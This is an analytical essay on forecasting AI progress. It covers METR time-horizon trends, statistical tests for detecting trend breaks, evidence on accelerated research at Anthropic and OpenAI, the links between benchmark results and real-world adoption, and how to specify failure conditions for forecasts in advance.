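The fall could be gentler at first if weak demand forced chip sellers to cut prices. A 60% cut would give buyers 2.5 times as much compute for the same money, equal to 2.7 years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year. But sellers can cut their margins only once. Chip designers also fund research from sales, so lower sales might slow later improvement in compute per dollar.

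*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) connects compute to time horizons with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more.

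If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λg/β. So when compute growth slows, training compute grows more slowly at once, and algorithmic progress later slows in the same proportion because researchers can run fewer additional experiments. If horizons rise as a power of effective compute, A · C, a 3.7-fold slowdown in compute growth would eventually lengthen their doubling time from four months to about 15. The change would be gradual, so it would be harder to detect than a sharp bend.

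In the model, only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so faster coding doesn't speed it up. That assumption now looks doubtful, because evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI assistance has sped up progress without faster growth in training compute.

### What keeps prices falling

The price of a fixed capability falls because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient, smaller models learn to do what only larger ones could, and competition cuts margins. These causes can stop at different times. *The Price of Progress* found a total fall of five- to tenfold a year and attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. If hardware and competition stopped contributing, a hundredfold fall that takes two years at the tenfold rate would take 4.2 years. Competition is the least dependable cause, because margins can shrink only so far and a chip shortage can widen them again.

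A slower fall in the price of an old capability does not by itself show a break in the trend. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of a performance level normally falls fastest at first. A forecaster should compare how fast each level's price is falling with how fast the prices of earlier levels fell at the same age. Otherwise, the normal slowdown will look like a break.

### Acceleration is a break too

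Epoch AI dates an upward break in its capabilities index to April 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since then. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* uses this speed-up as a check on METR's chart, which also became steeper in 2024. The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of METR's tasks explains the steeper trend, although the two measures cover many of the same models.

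Epoch AI studied four capability measures and found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted three of them best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, an index of results on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the data did not give a precise growth rate.

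They also did not isolate a cause. Over the same few months, companies used more compute to run models, did more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The April date may also be too early, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model later in 2024. A fitted line that can bend but not jump has to start bending before a real jump to reach the higher points that follow.

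### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for a more recent acceleration inside one company, Anthropic. According to Infobae, it worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks, and published its findings on 5 November. The report, as quoted by thezvi, lists internal benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews.

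Since October 2025, progress on Anthropic's own index has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress per year. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was 1.3 to 3 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, a wider range.

Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR tested its estimate of 1.9 by trying other statistical methods, changing the benchmarks and leaving out certain models, and that almost every version still gave a speed-up of about two. However, Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7, and METR attributed its higher figure to the new, unreleased models.

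From the same scores, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. He allows for Claude Mythos's much larger training run, since such an increase usually gives a one-off jump in capability. For example, suppose a company's index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If five of those points came from one unusually large training run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, which is 1.4 times the old rate rather than 1.9.

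Ord's reading is plausible, and the next few models should help settle it. If Mythos was a single jump, their scores should rise at the slower rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but they are the main evidence that outsiders can examine.

METR was sure that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but did not think they explained why it had lasted. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9 in the measured rate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

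The published evidence for the 80% is thin. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself, and researchers described how it helped them. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by as much.

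The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding does not directly contradict METR's, because training compute is only one input, and companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents could count in both explanations, as an input in one and as AI's help in the other.

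Progress could keep accelerating without extra money if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, but if rising inputs drove the change, the faster slope will last only as long as companies can keep increasing them. The evidence that could settle which explanation is right is not public. Xataka reports that Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms, along with the analysis of several bottlenecks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who called the details commercially sensitive and feared they would give others "a road map" for going faster.

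Progress at the frontier may also have sped up less than Anthropic's own progress did. Naam attributes much of the company's public speed-up to catching up with its rivals, and Rodriguez reports that the speed-up looks smaller when one compares Anthropic's models with other companies'. A company can double its own rate of improvement for a while by closing a gap, even if the best models improve no faster. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

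METR raised further doubts about its own estimate. AP notes that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. The cause of the acceleration also matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to compute or other inputs (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

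There is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, but much weaker evidence that the frontier as a whole has sped up by 1.9 times. Outsiders have little basis for checking the 80% figure.

### Testing for a break

Statisticians test for a break by checking whether two lines fit the data much better than one. The simplest method, Chow's test, requires the forecaster to choose the date of the possible break for reasons outside the data, such as the launch of the first reasoning model. The forecaster fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the periods before and after that date. If the separate lines reduce the errors by more than chance would normally allow, the test indicates a break.

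The test becomes misleading if the forecaster chooses the date to test by looking for where the line seems to bend. A noisy series nearly always has some date that looks like a turning point. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. To allow for a search through most of a series, the forecaster needs a difference of roughly three standard errors instead of two. If METR picked October 2025 because Anthropic's line bends there, its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is somewhat too narrow.

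The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method can detect a break in the trend without a date chosen in advance. Each time a new model appears, the forecaster measures how far it falls short of the trend, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary noise, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would become negative, the forecaster resets it to zero. Isolated shortfalls soon disappear from the total, while a series of them pushes it over an alarm threshold. A second total can track how far models exceed the trend, to detect acceleration.

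Checking again after every new reading is another source of false alarms. If someone repeats an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential monitoring keeps the total at 5% by using a stricter threshold at each check. Anyone who updates a capability chart with every release and checks each time whether the trend has broken needs this correction.

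### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose the doubling time lengthens from four months to eight, and a new model appears every two months. The old trend predicts half a doubling between models, but the actual gain is now a quarter. The first model falls short of the old trend by 0.25 doublings, the second by 0.5, the third by 0.75 and the fourth by one.

Each reading also has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, which is realistic for METR's earlier measurements, whose error bars were about a factor of two in each direction. After eight months, the average shortfall over four models is 0.625 doublings. Its standard error is 0.5/√4, or 0.25, so the shortfall is 2.5 standard errors.

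Now suppose the errors accumulate, as in the random-walk model for prices. A bad step then lowers every later reading, so later models do not average it away. After n steps, the expected shortfall is 0.25n doublings and its standard error is 0.5√n. Their ratio is also 0.5√n, which reaches 2.5 only after 25 steps, or 50 months.

| Models since the break | Months | Shortfall in standard errors, independent errors | Shortfall in standard errors, accumulating errors |
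|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 50 | 32.5 | 2.5 |

The same slowdown takes eight months to show in one case and over four years in the other. Real capability data contain both kinds of error, because each test is imprecise and progress comes in irregular steps, so the delay should fall between the two.

Even eight months is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the old slope exactly and when the break happened. With a threshold of two standard errors, the forecaster would detect the slowdown after four models only about 69% of the time. A CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard error and an alarm threshold of four standard errors would typically go off at the fifth model, after ten months, and would give a false alarm only about once in 340 readings.

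Recent horizon measurements are also noisier. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of nearly one doubling rather than half a doubling. With errors that large, even if they are independent, it takes seven models and 14 months to reach 2.5 standard errors. Adding long tasks to METR's suite therefore improves the latest reading and shortens the time a slowdown could go unnoticed.

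Breaks in a price trend can take far longer to detect. In the earlier constructed example, a price fell fivefold a year over six yearly changes, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. If the logarithmic rate halved, the price would fall about 2.2-fold a year. Because errors accumulate from year to year and the slope was estimated from only six changes, the shortfall would take nearly 20 years to reach 2.5 standard errors. It would never exceed 2.9 standard errors, because the estimate of the old slope was too uncertain.

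Watching the inputs can give an earlier warning, because spending plans and chip production change before the models that depend on them appear. The podcast with Sevilla and Edelman allowed an extra year or so for a slowdown in compute growth to show up in released models. But a forecaster who watches only inputs can miss a break. The growth of training compute gave no reason to expect the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

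## From the trend to a claim about the world

A scenario forecast can fail even if its capability and price trends both continue. Suppose a forecaster predicts that, by the end of 2028, AI agents will do most of the programming at a large insurance company. No time horizon or token price is about insurance companies, so the forecaster needs linking assumptions to get from the measured trends to that outcome. A typical chain has five premises:

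1. AI systems pass tests that contain longer and longer tasks.
2. The tests resemble the company's work closely enough for success to carry over.
3. The agents are reliable enough for the company to use their work unchecked.
4. The total cost, including any checking that remains, is lower than the cost of employing programmers.
5. The company reorganises its work around the agents.

Trend data bear directly on the first premise and on part of the fourth. The others need separate evidence.

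### How the probabilities combine

Suppose the first premise is certain, and the forecaster gives each of the other four an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so at least one premise probably fails. To be 80% confident that all the premises hold, the forecaster would need to be about 95% confident in each of the other four.

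The probabilities have to be conditional because the links are related. Reliable agents need less checking, so they are more likely to be cheap. A forecaster might see a 60% chance that agents will cost less than programmers, but an 80% chance if their work needs no checking. Using the 60% in the calculation would count the risk of unreliable work twice and lower the result to 31%.

But 41% may be too low for the outcome, since the chain describes only one route to it. Even if the agents' work does need checking, the company might still find them worth using. Suppose there is then a 50% chance that they cost less than programmers and again an 80% chance that the company reorganises. This second route raises the total to 47%. Someone who splits a forecast into many steps and forgets the other routes can dismiss the outcome too confidently.

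Each link also has to hold by the forecast's date. A forecast for 2028 should use the chance that companies will reorganise by then, even if the chance that they eventually will is 80%.

### What METR's tests leave out

METR listed five ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Nathan Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), a critique of the time-horizon chart. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The AI systems don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require them to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the system changes it.

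METR combined such features into a messiness score out of 16. Second Thoughts reports that the longer tasks in the original suite averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it tested, but that is little help with work messier than anything in the suite.

Witkin argues that METR should have made performance on the messier half of its tasks the main result. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of them. This is a fair criticism of the horizon's level, although messier tasks may also be longer, which would lower the success rate anyway. He also found signs that models could have seen some of the tasks in training. Of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's largest task set, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. The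 engineers who set the human times came mostly from METR's professional network.

Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. That is too strong a claim about the trend, because ErnestScribbler found that large errors in the human times barely changed the doubling time. But Witkin's objections are serious for an employer, who needs to know the level of capability.

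### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The strongest evidence against the second link comes from AI companies' records of their own work. Naam reads data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He infers horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

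OpenAI has published two posts with such data. The first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' requests, and bases task length on an estimate of how long a person would take. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) gives rates for tasks that agents completed on their own. According to Naam, it uses an updated method, so joining the two series would be a mistake.

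The November rates allow a rough check on Naam's 16 minutes. The last two rows below come from placing each range of task lengths at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and drawing the kind of success curve that METR uses through the two points:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
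| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's figure partly by luck. His figure includes an upward adjustment that the October result doesn't, and the calculation extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes; at 37%, it would have been 10 minutes. All of these values are still far below nine hours.

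The nine-hour estimate is less certain than it looks because it depends on converting index points into task lengths. In Naam's chart of METR's own measurements, Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, whereas the nine-hour estimate is 33 times, although a newer model would probably have a longer horizon than four hours.

There is less to check for Google. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its latest model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and concludes that humans remain involved even where agents have automated parts of the work. This fits Naam's general argument but does not establish the nine-minute figure.

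### Explaining the gap

Part of the gap may arise because the sources measure different people's times. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly notes that someone who already knew the code might finish one of METR's tasks sooner. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experts, a tenfold correction would shrink the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. But tenfold is Naam's upper estimate, and OpenAI's description, "the estimated time a human would take", doesn't specify how well that human knows the code.

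Researchers also give agents vague or impossible tasks, while METR's instructions are meant to be unambiguous. Whether to adjust for this depends on the forecast. An estimate of what a model can do should exclude requests that nobody could fulfil, but a forecast of whether agents will replace programmers should include the vague ones, because working out what a colleague wants is part of a programmer's job.

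The mix of tasks can also change over time. OpenAI warned that part of the rise in its success rates may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports. In October, agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run models. If those were the only two kinds of work and neither success rate changed, an increase in monitoring from a tenth of all requests to half would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 52%. If researchers instead gave better agents harder work, the overall rate would understate the agents' progress.

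### Whether the gap is constant

Many forecasters can accept Naam's gap and still keep most of their forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the benchmark and real-work horizons both double every four months, real work lags the benchmark by 20 months but improves just as fast. Naam points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings.

That reply fails if the gap is growing, as Naam says it is. In the constructed example below, the benchmark's 80% horizon starts at 8.8 hours and doubles every four months. The horizon for real work starts at 16 minutes and doubles every four months if the gap is constant, or every eight if it widens:

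| Task length at 80% success | Benchmark | Real work, constant gap | Real work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours | Now | 20 months | 40 months |
| 40 hours | 9 months | 29 months | 58 months |
| 167 hours | 17 months | 37 months | 74 months |

If the gap is constant, every milestone arrives 20 months late, and a forecaster can correct the benchmark dates by adding 20 months. No fixed correction works if the gap widens, because the delay then grows from 40 months to 57.

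Naam cites the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October as evidence that the gap widened. The calculation from OpenAI's November rates also gives slow growth at 80%, from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. At 50%, however, the horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Doubling every four months would have given 3.4-fold growth, so the gap at 50% widened only slightly.

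The 50% result is also more dependable. Changing the October rate for longer tasks by two percentage points in either direction keeps the 50% horizon between 126 and 139 minutes, while the 80% horizon varies by more than a factor of two. The published rates are therefore better evidence that the gap is large than that it is widening rapidly. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

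There is still a reason to expect some widening. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration on its capability measures may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. If AI improves more slowly at those tasks, they will make up a growing share of companies' remaining work.

### Reliability and the cost of checking

The success rate a company needs depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a finished task is worth $100, an attempt costs $5, and the company uses the result unchecked. The agent then pays for itself at a success rate above 53% if a mistake costs $100, and above 91% if a mistake costs $1,000. Neither a 50% horizon nor an 80% horizon uses the right success rate for every job.

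Many agents don't meet the higher standard. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Someone therefore has to check the apparent successes as well as the failures.

In another constructed example, a programmer would charge $300 for a task. An agent's attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $100, and if the agent fails, the programmer does the task anyway. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, using the agent first costs $351 on average, $51 more than going straight to the programmer. At October's 46%, it costs $282, a saving of 6%. Making the agent's tokens free would save only another $20, while halving the time spent on checking would save $50.

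OpenAI's behaviour shows that agents can be worth using well before anyone can trust them without checking their work. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. Employees said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are hypothetical, and few companies have OpenAI's expertise or its access to cheap computing. But they are evidence for the second route in the probability calculation, in which a company adopts agents and keeps checking their work.

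Open-ended research has been harder for agents. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked for six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents produced and rejected both. The agents had abandoned promising directions early and left more than half of their budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew the papers were AI-generated. Still, the agents failed at deciding what to try next, a skill that tests with a fixed goal and an automatic scorer barely measure.

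### More code, fewer extra products

Even useful agents may change a company's output less than its activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so there is little evidence that users benefited in proportion to the extra coding.

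One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of making a product. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test the result. If coding originally took about 36% of the work, and a team now writes code 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Alternatively, some of the extra code may have been unnecessary. Organisations may also need time to adjust, in which case releases will catch up later. These explanations imply different forecasts, and the gap between 180% and 30% doesn't show which is right.

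OpenAI's figures have a similar pattern. Infobae reports that agents' working time per researcher rose 11-fold between May and October. Yet the Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Most of the increase in agent use is recent, so some of the benefit may appear only in later models.

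METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is evidence on the other side. thezvi puts that doubling several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, while Naam calculates that the original scenario's estimate of the length of real tasks AI can complete was more than 100 times too high. Both could be right if AI doing many short tasks under supervision speeds up research more than the scenario assumed. A scenario can therefore be wrong about one step leading to an outcome and still be right, or even too cautious, about the outcome itself.

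### What the two trends support by themselves

Without any linking assumptions, a forecaster can say that if the slope since 2023 continues, the best AI systems will complete about half of month-long tasks like METR's at some point in 2027 or early 2028. They can also say that the price of a given score on the tests in the price studies will probably fall another five- to 13-fold in a year. Combining the two into a price for month-long tasks requires the linking assumption that the price of long software tasks falls at a similar rate, because the price studies mostly used mathematics, science questions and puzzle games.

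The trends can also count against a scenario. Suppose the insurance company's agents would need to complete 40-hour tasks with 80% success, and the trend doesn't reach that level on the benchmark until 2029. If the company's real work is harder than the benchmark, the 2028 forecast is too early, however much the company is willing to reorganise. If the trend instead reaches that level in 2027, it supports only the first of the forecast's five premises.

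## Stating the failure conditions in advance

Once forecasters have seen a result, they can nearly always reconcile it with the forecast. Suppose someone predicts that time horizons will keep doubling every four months, and the next few models fall well short. The forecaster could blame a noisy reading, a saturated test, a change in the tasks, or a better model that the company hasn't released. All four do happen, so each is a reasonable explanation to consider. If the trend really had broken, and each explanation still had an independent 30% chance of looking plausible, the forecaster would have at least one plausible excuse 76% of the time.

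A failure condition is an observation that would count against a stated part of the forecast. The forecaster names it in advance, with a threshold and a date, and so has to decide how much noise to allow and what counts as a saturated test before knowing which answer would be convenient.

### Risky predictions, rescues and signposts

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper made the general argument for stating failure conditions in advance. When he was young, he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used his theory to explain the case, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to regard this ability to explain everything as a weakness. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that the sun bends passing starlight by a particular amount.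 If astronomers had found no bending when they photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse, Einstein's theory would have been in serious doubt.

Popper argued that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who rejected the theory would have expected something else. "AI will be more capable in 2028" is hardly risky, because people who expect a slowdown predict the same thing. A forecaster can measure the risk by estimating how likely the result would be if a rival view were true.

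Scientists don't usually abandon a theory after one bad result, and Imre Lakatos argued that they are often right not to. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described how they protect a central theory by changing auxiliary assumptions. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846, close to its predicted position. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without it.

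Lakatos judged a change made to save a theory by whether it predicted something new that turned out to be true. Forecasters can judge explanations for a missed trend the same way. If the trend was missed because a company withheld a better model, that model should score on the old trend line once someone tests it. If the test is saturated, the missing gains should show up on longer tasks. A forecaster who offers either explanation should give a date by which they expect the evidence to appear.

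Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND devised for the US Army, helps with choosing what to test. Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the method. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for those that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning plausible events could make them fail within the plan's lifetime. For each of these, the planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less secure.

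A signpost usually comes earlier than a failure condition. If a forecast relies on growing computing power, a cut in chip makers' production plans is a signpost, but the forecast has not failed until capability or price falls behind it. The forecast that agents will take over the insurance company's programming depends on the assumption that tests resemble the company's own work, which could plausibly be wrong. That assumption needs a failure condition more than the assumption that the company will still exist does.

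### The parts of a usable condition

"The forecast fails if progress slows down" sounds like a failure condition, but two people could look at the same data and disagree about whether it had been met. A constructed version with all its parts leaves much less to argue about:

| Part | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The 80% time horizon doubles every four months |
| Measure | The 80% horizon of the best publicly released model |
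| Named source | METR's first published estimate on its November 2026 suite |
| Threshold | Below 40 hours |
| Date | Models released by 30 June 2028 |
| Judge | A statistician from outside the forecaster's organisation, chosen at the start |
| Verdict | The four-month doubling has failed, but the price claim stands |
| Void conditions | METR stops publishing, or its error bars become too wide |

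Small details in a failure condition can decide whether the forecast counts as wrong. The condition uses METR's first published estimate because METR sometimes corrects its figures, as it did in March 2026. Otherwise, a model could pass the threshold in June and fail it in September after a correction. The judge decides cases that the wording doesn't settle, such as a model that only a few approved customers can use.

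Published conditions often have only some of these parts. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners revise their slower scenarios when AI systems can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks. Their condition includes a capability and a consequence, but no success rate, source or date. On a success curve like the one METR fits, with a slope b of 0.6, a system that completes one project in ten is 3.7 doublings of time horizon behind one that completes half of them. At four months per doubling, without a success rate, the date when planners should act is uncertain by about 15 months.

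A threshold also needs a reason. In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published critique of AI forecasts, Saks (2026) applied a statistical correction from finance to a well-known forecast. He predicted in advance that it would widen the forecast's confidence interval by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, and he reported the failure in full. Without the threshold, he could have counted any widening as a success. But he had chosen 2.3 by intuition, so the result showed that his guess was bad and revealed little about the correction itself. Zhu's rule for choosing the length of his price data was better justified, because he based it on the minimum number of data points he wanted.

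### Separate conditions for speed and price

A forecast of a four-month doubling needs a failure condition for progress that is too fast as well as too slow. Otherwise the forecaster has predicted "every four months or faster", and no amount of acceleration could count against the forecast.

The price claim needs its own failure condition because it can fail while the capability claim holds. If chips became scarce, sellers might charge more for old levels of capability while companies spent even more on frontier models. Capability and price share some causes, especially better algorithms, so a failed price claim is a reason to examine the capability claim. But the forecaster should say in advance that a failed price claim is not a reason to drop the capability claim.

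### A constructed set of conditions

Suppose a forecaster predicts on 1 January 2027 that horizons will double every four months and that the price of a fixed capability will fall tenfold a year. The forecaster also claims that an insurance company will benefit from both trends. At the start, the best public model has an 80% horizon of five hours, and an agent costs the insurer $120 for each completed eight-hour job. All the numbers are invented, and an outside statistician judges every row:

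| Condition | Claim tested | Measure and source | Met if | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast side | Horizons double every four months | 80% horizon of the best public model, from METR | Above 43 hours | 31 August 2027 |
| Cost per task | Cheaper AI makes finished work cheaper | Total spending per completed job, from the insurer's accounts | Above $80 | 31 December 2027 |
| Slow side | Horizons double every four months | 80% horizon of the best public model, from METR | Below 40 hours | 30 June 2028 |
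| Linking assumption | Agents improve as fast on the insurer's jobs as on METR's tasks | Growth in METR's 80% horizon, compared with growth in the 50% horizon on a sample of the insurer's jobs | METR's figure has grown by at least 1.6 more doublings | 30 June 2028 |
| Price | The price of a fixed score falls tenfold a year | Cheapest cost per question on five named tests, from Epoch AI | Total fall of less than tenfold | 31 December 2028 |
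| Void | Applies to the fast and slow sides | METR's 95% interval | Upper end over eight times the lower end, with the threshold between them | Either test date |

A condition that is met counts only against the claim in its row. The capability rows use the 80% horizon because the 50% horizon is too long to track. If the 50% horizon started at a working week, it would reach about 900 hours by mid-2028, and few people would take a timed test that lasts five months. But the 80% horizon can fall when a model improves only on the longest tasks, so the judge should also look at the underlying success rates.

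The two capability thresholds come from an error band. One source of error is the reading itself, with a standard error of half a doubling. Progress is also uneven, with random shocks of 0.2 doublings every two months that accumulate. Finally, the forecaster may have misjudged the rate of doubling by 10%:

| In doublings | After 8 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 2.0 | 4.5 |
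| Error in the reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accumulated shocks | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error in the rate | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Combined standard error | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Threshold, 1.645 standard errors away | 3.10 (fast side) | 3.02 (slow side) |

Starting from five hours, 3.10 doublings give 43 hours and 3.02 give about 40. If the forecast is right, each condition has a 5% chance of being met by accident.

The dates depend on how long a change takes to show. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the slow-side condition would detect it 63% of the time after a year and 80% of the time after 18 months, so the forecaster waits 18 months. The fast side can have an earlier date because, over eight months, a two-month doubling time adds two doublings to the expected growth, while an eight-month doubling time removes only one. The fast-side condition would detect a two-month doubling time 91% of the time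 by August 2027.

For the price condition, suppose the price record is as short and noisy as in the earlier example, where a two-year forecast had a standard error of 0.49 in base-10 logarithms. The forecast fall is a hundredfold, or 2.0 in logarithms. The one-sided 5% limit is about two standard errors below that, so the condition is met if the price falls by less than roughly tenfold. If the logarithmic rate of decline halved, the condition would be met only about half the time. This test is weak, but with these data a stricter one would produce more false alarms. The tests should also use scores that models reached some time ago, to avoid the steep early fall in price.

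A completed job costs $120 because each attempt costs $40 to run and $20 to check, and half of the attempts succeed. A tenfold price fall would reduce the cost of running an attempt to $4 and the cost of a completed job to $48, which is only a 2.5-fold fall. At the edge of the one-year error band, the price falls 2.2-fold and a completed job costs $76. The $80 threshold therefore leaves a little room for sampling error in the success rate. The failure condition would be met if agents used eight times as many tokens at the tenfold lower price, since an attempt would then cost $32 to run and a completed job would cost $104. Waiting another year would make the test worse, because checking would account for nearly all of the cost, which would then barely depend on the price of AI.

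The linking condition compares growth on METR's tasks with growth on the insurer's jobs, which takes a reading of each at the start and at the end. If each of the four readings has an error of half a doubling, the comparison has a standard error of one doubling, and the difference must exceed 1.6 doublings to meet the condition at the 5% level. If the doubling time were eight months on the insurer's jobs and still four months on METR's tasks, the difference would reach 2.25 doublings by June 2028, and the condition would be met 73% of the time.

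The void condition depends on how precise the reading is. With a standard error of half a doubling, the upper end of the 95% interval is about four times the lower end. If the upper end is eight times the lower end, the chance of a false alarm on the slow side rises from 5% to about 8%. METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed this test, since its upper end was 4.3 times its lower end. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would have failed, because the ratio was 13 and 40 hours lies between its ends.

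A test is most likely to saturate when AI is improving fast, so voiding every reading from a saturated test would cancel the fast-side test just when it was needed. The table therefore voids a reading only if its interval includes the threshold. If METR could only place a model's horizon between 60 and 900 hours, that would still show it was above 43 hours.

### False alarms add up

Each condition has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning that it is met even though its claim is true. If the five conditions were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The conditions in the table share some readings, so they aren't independent, but the chance can't exceed 25% however they are related.

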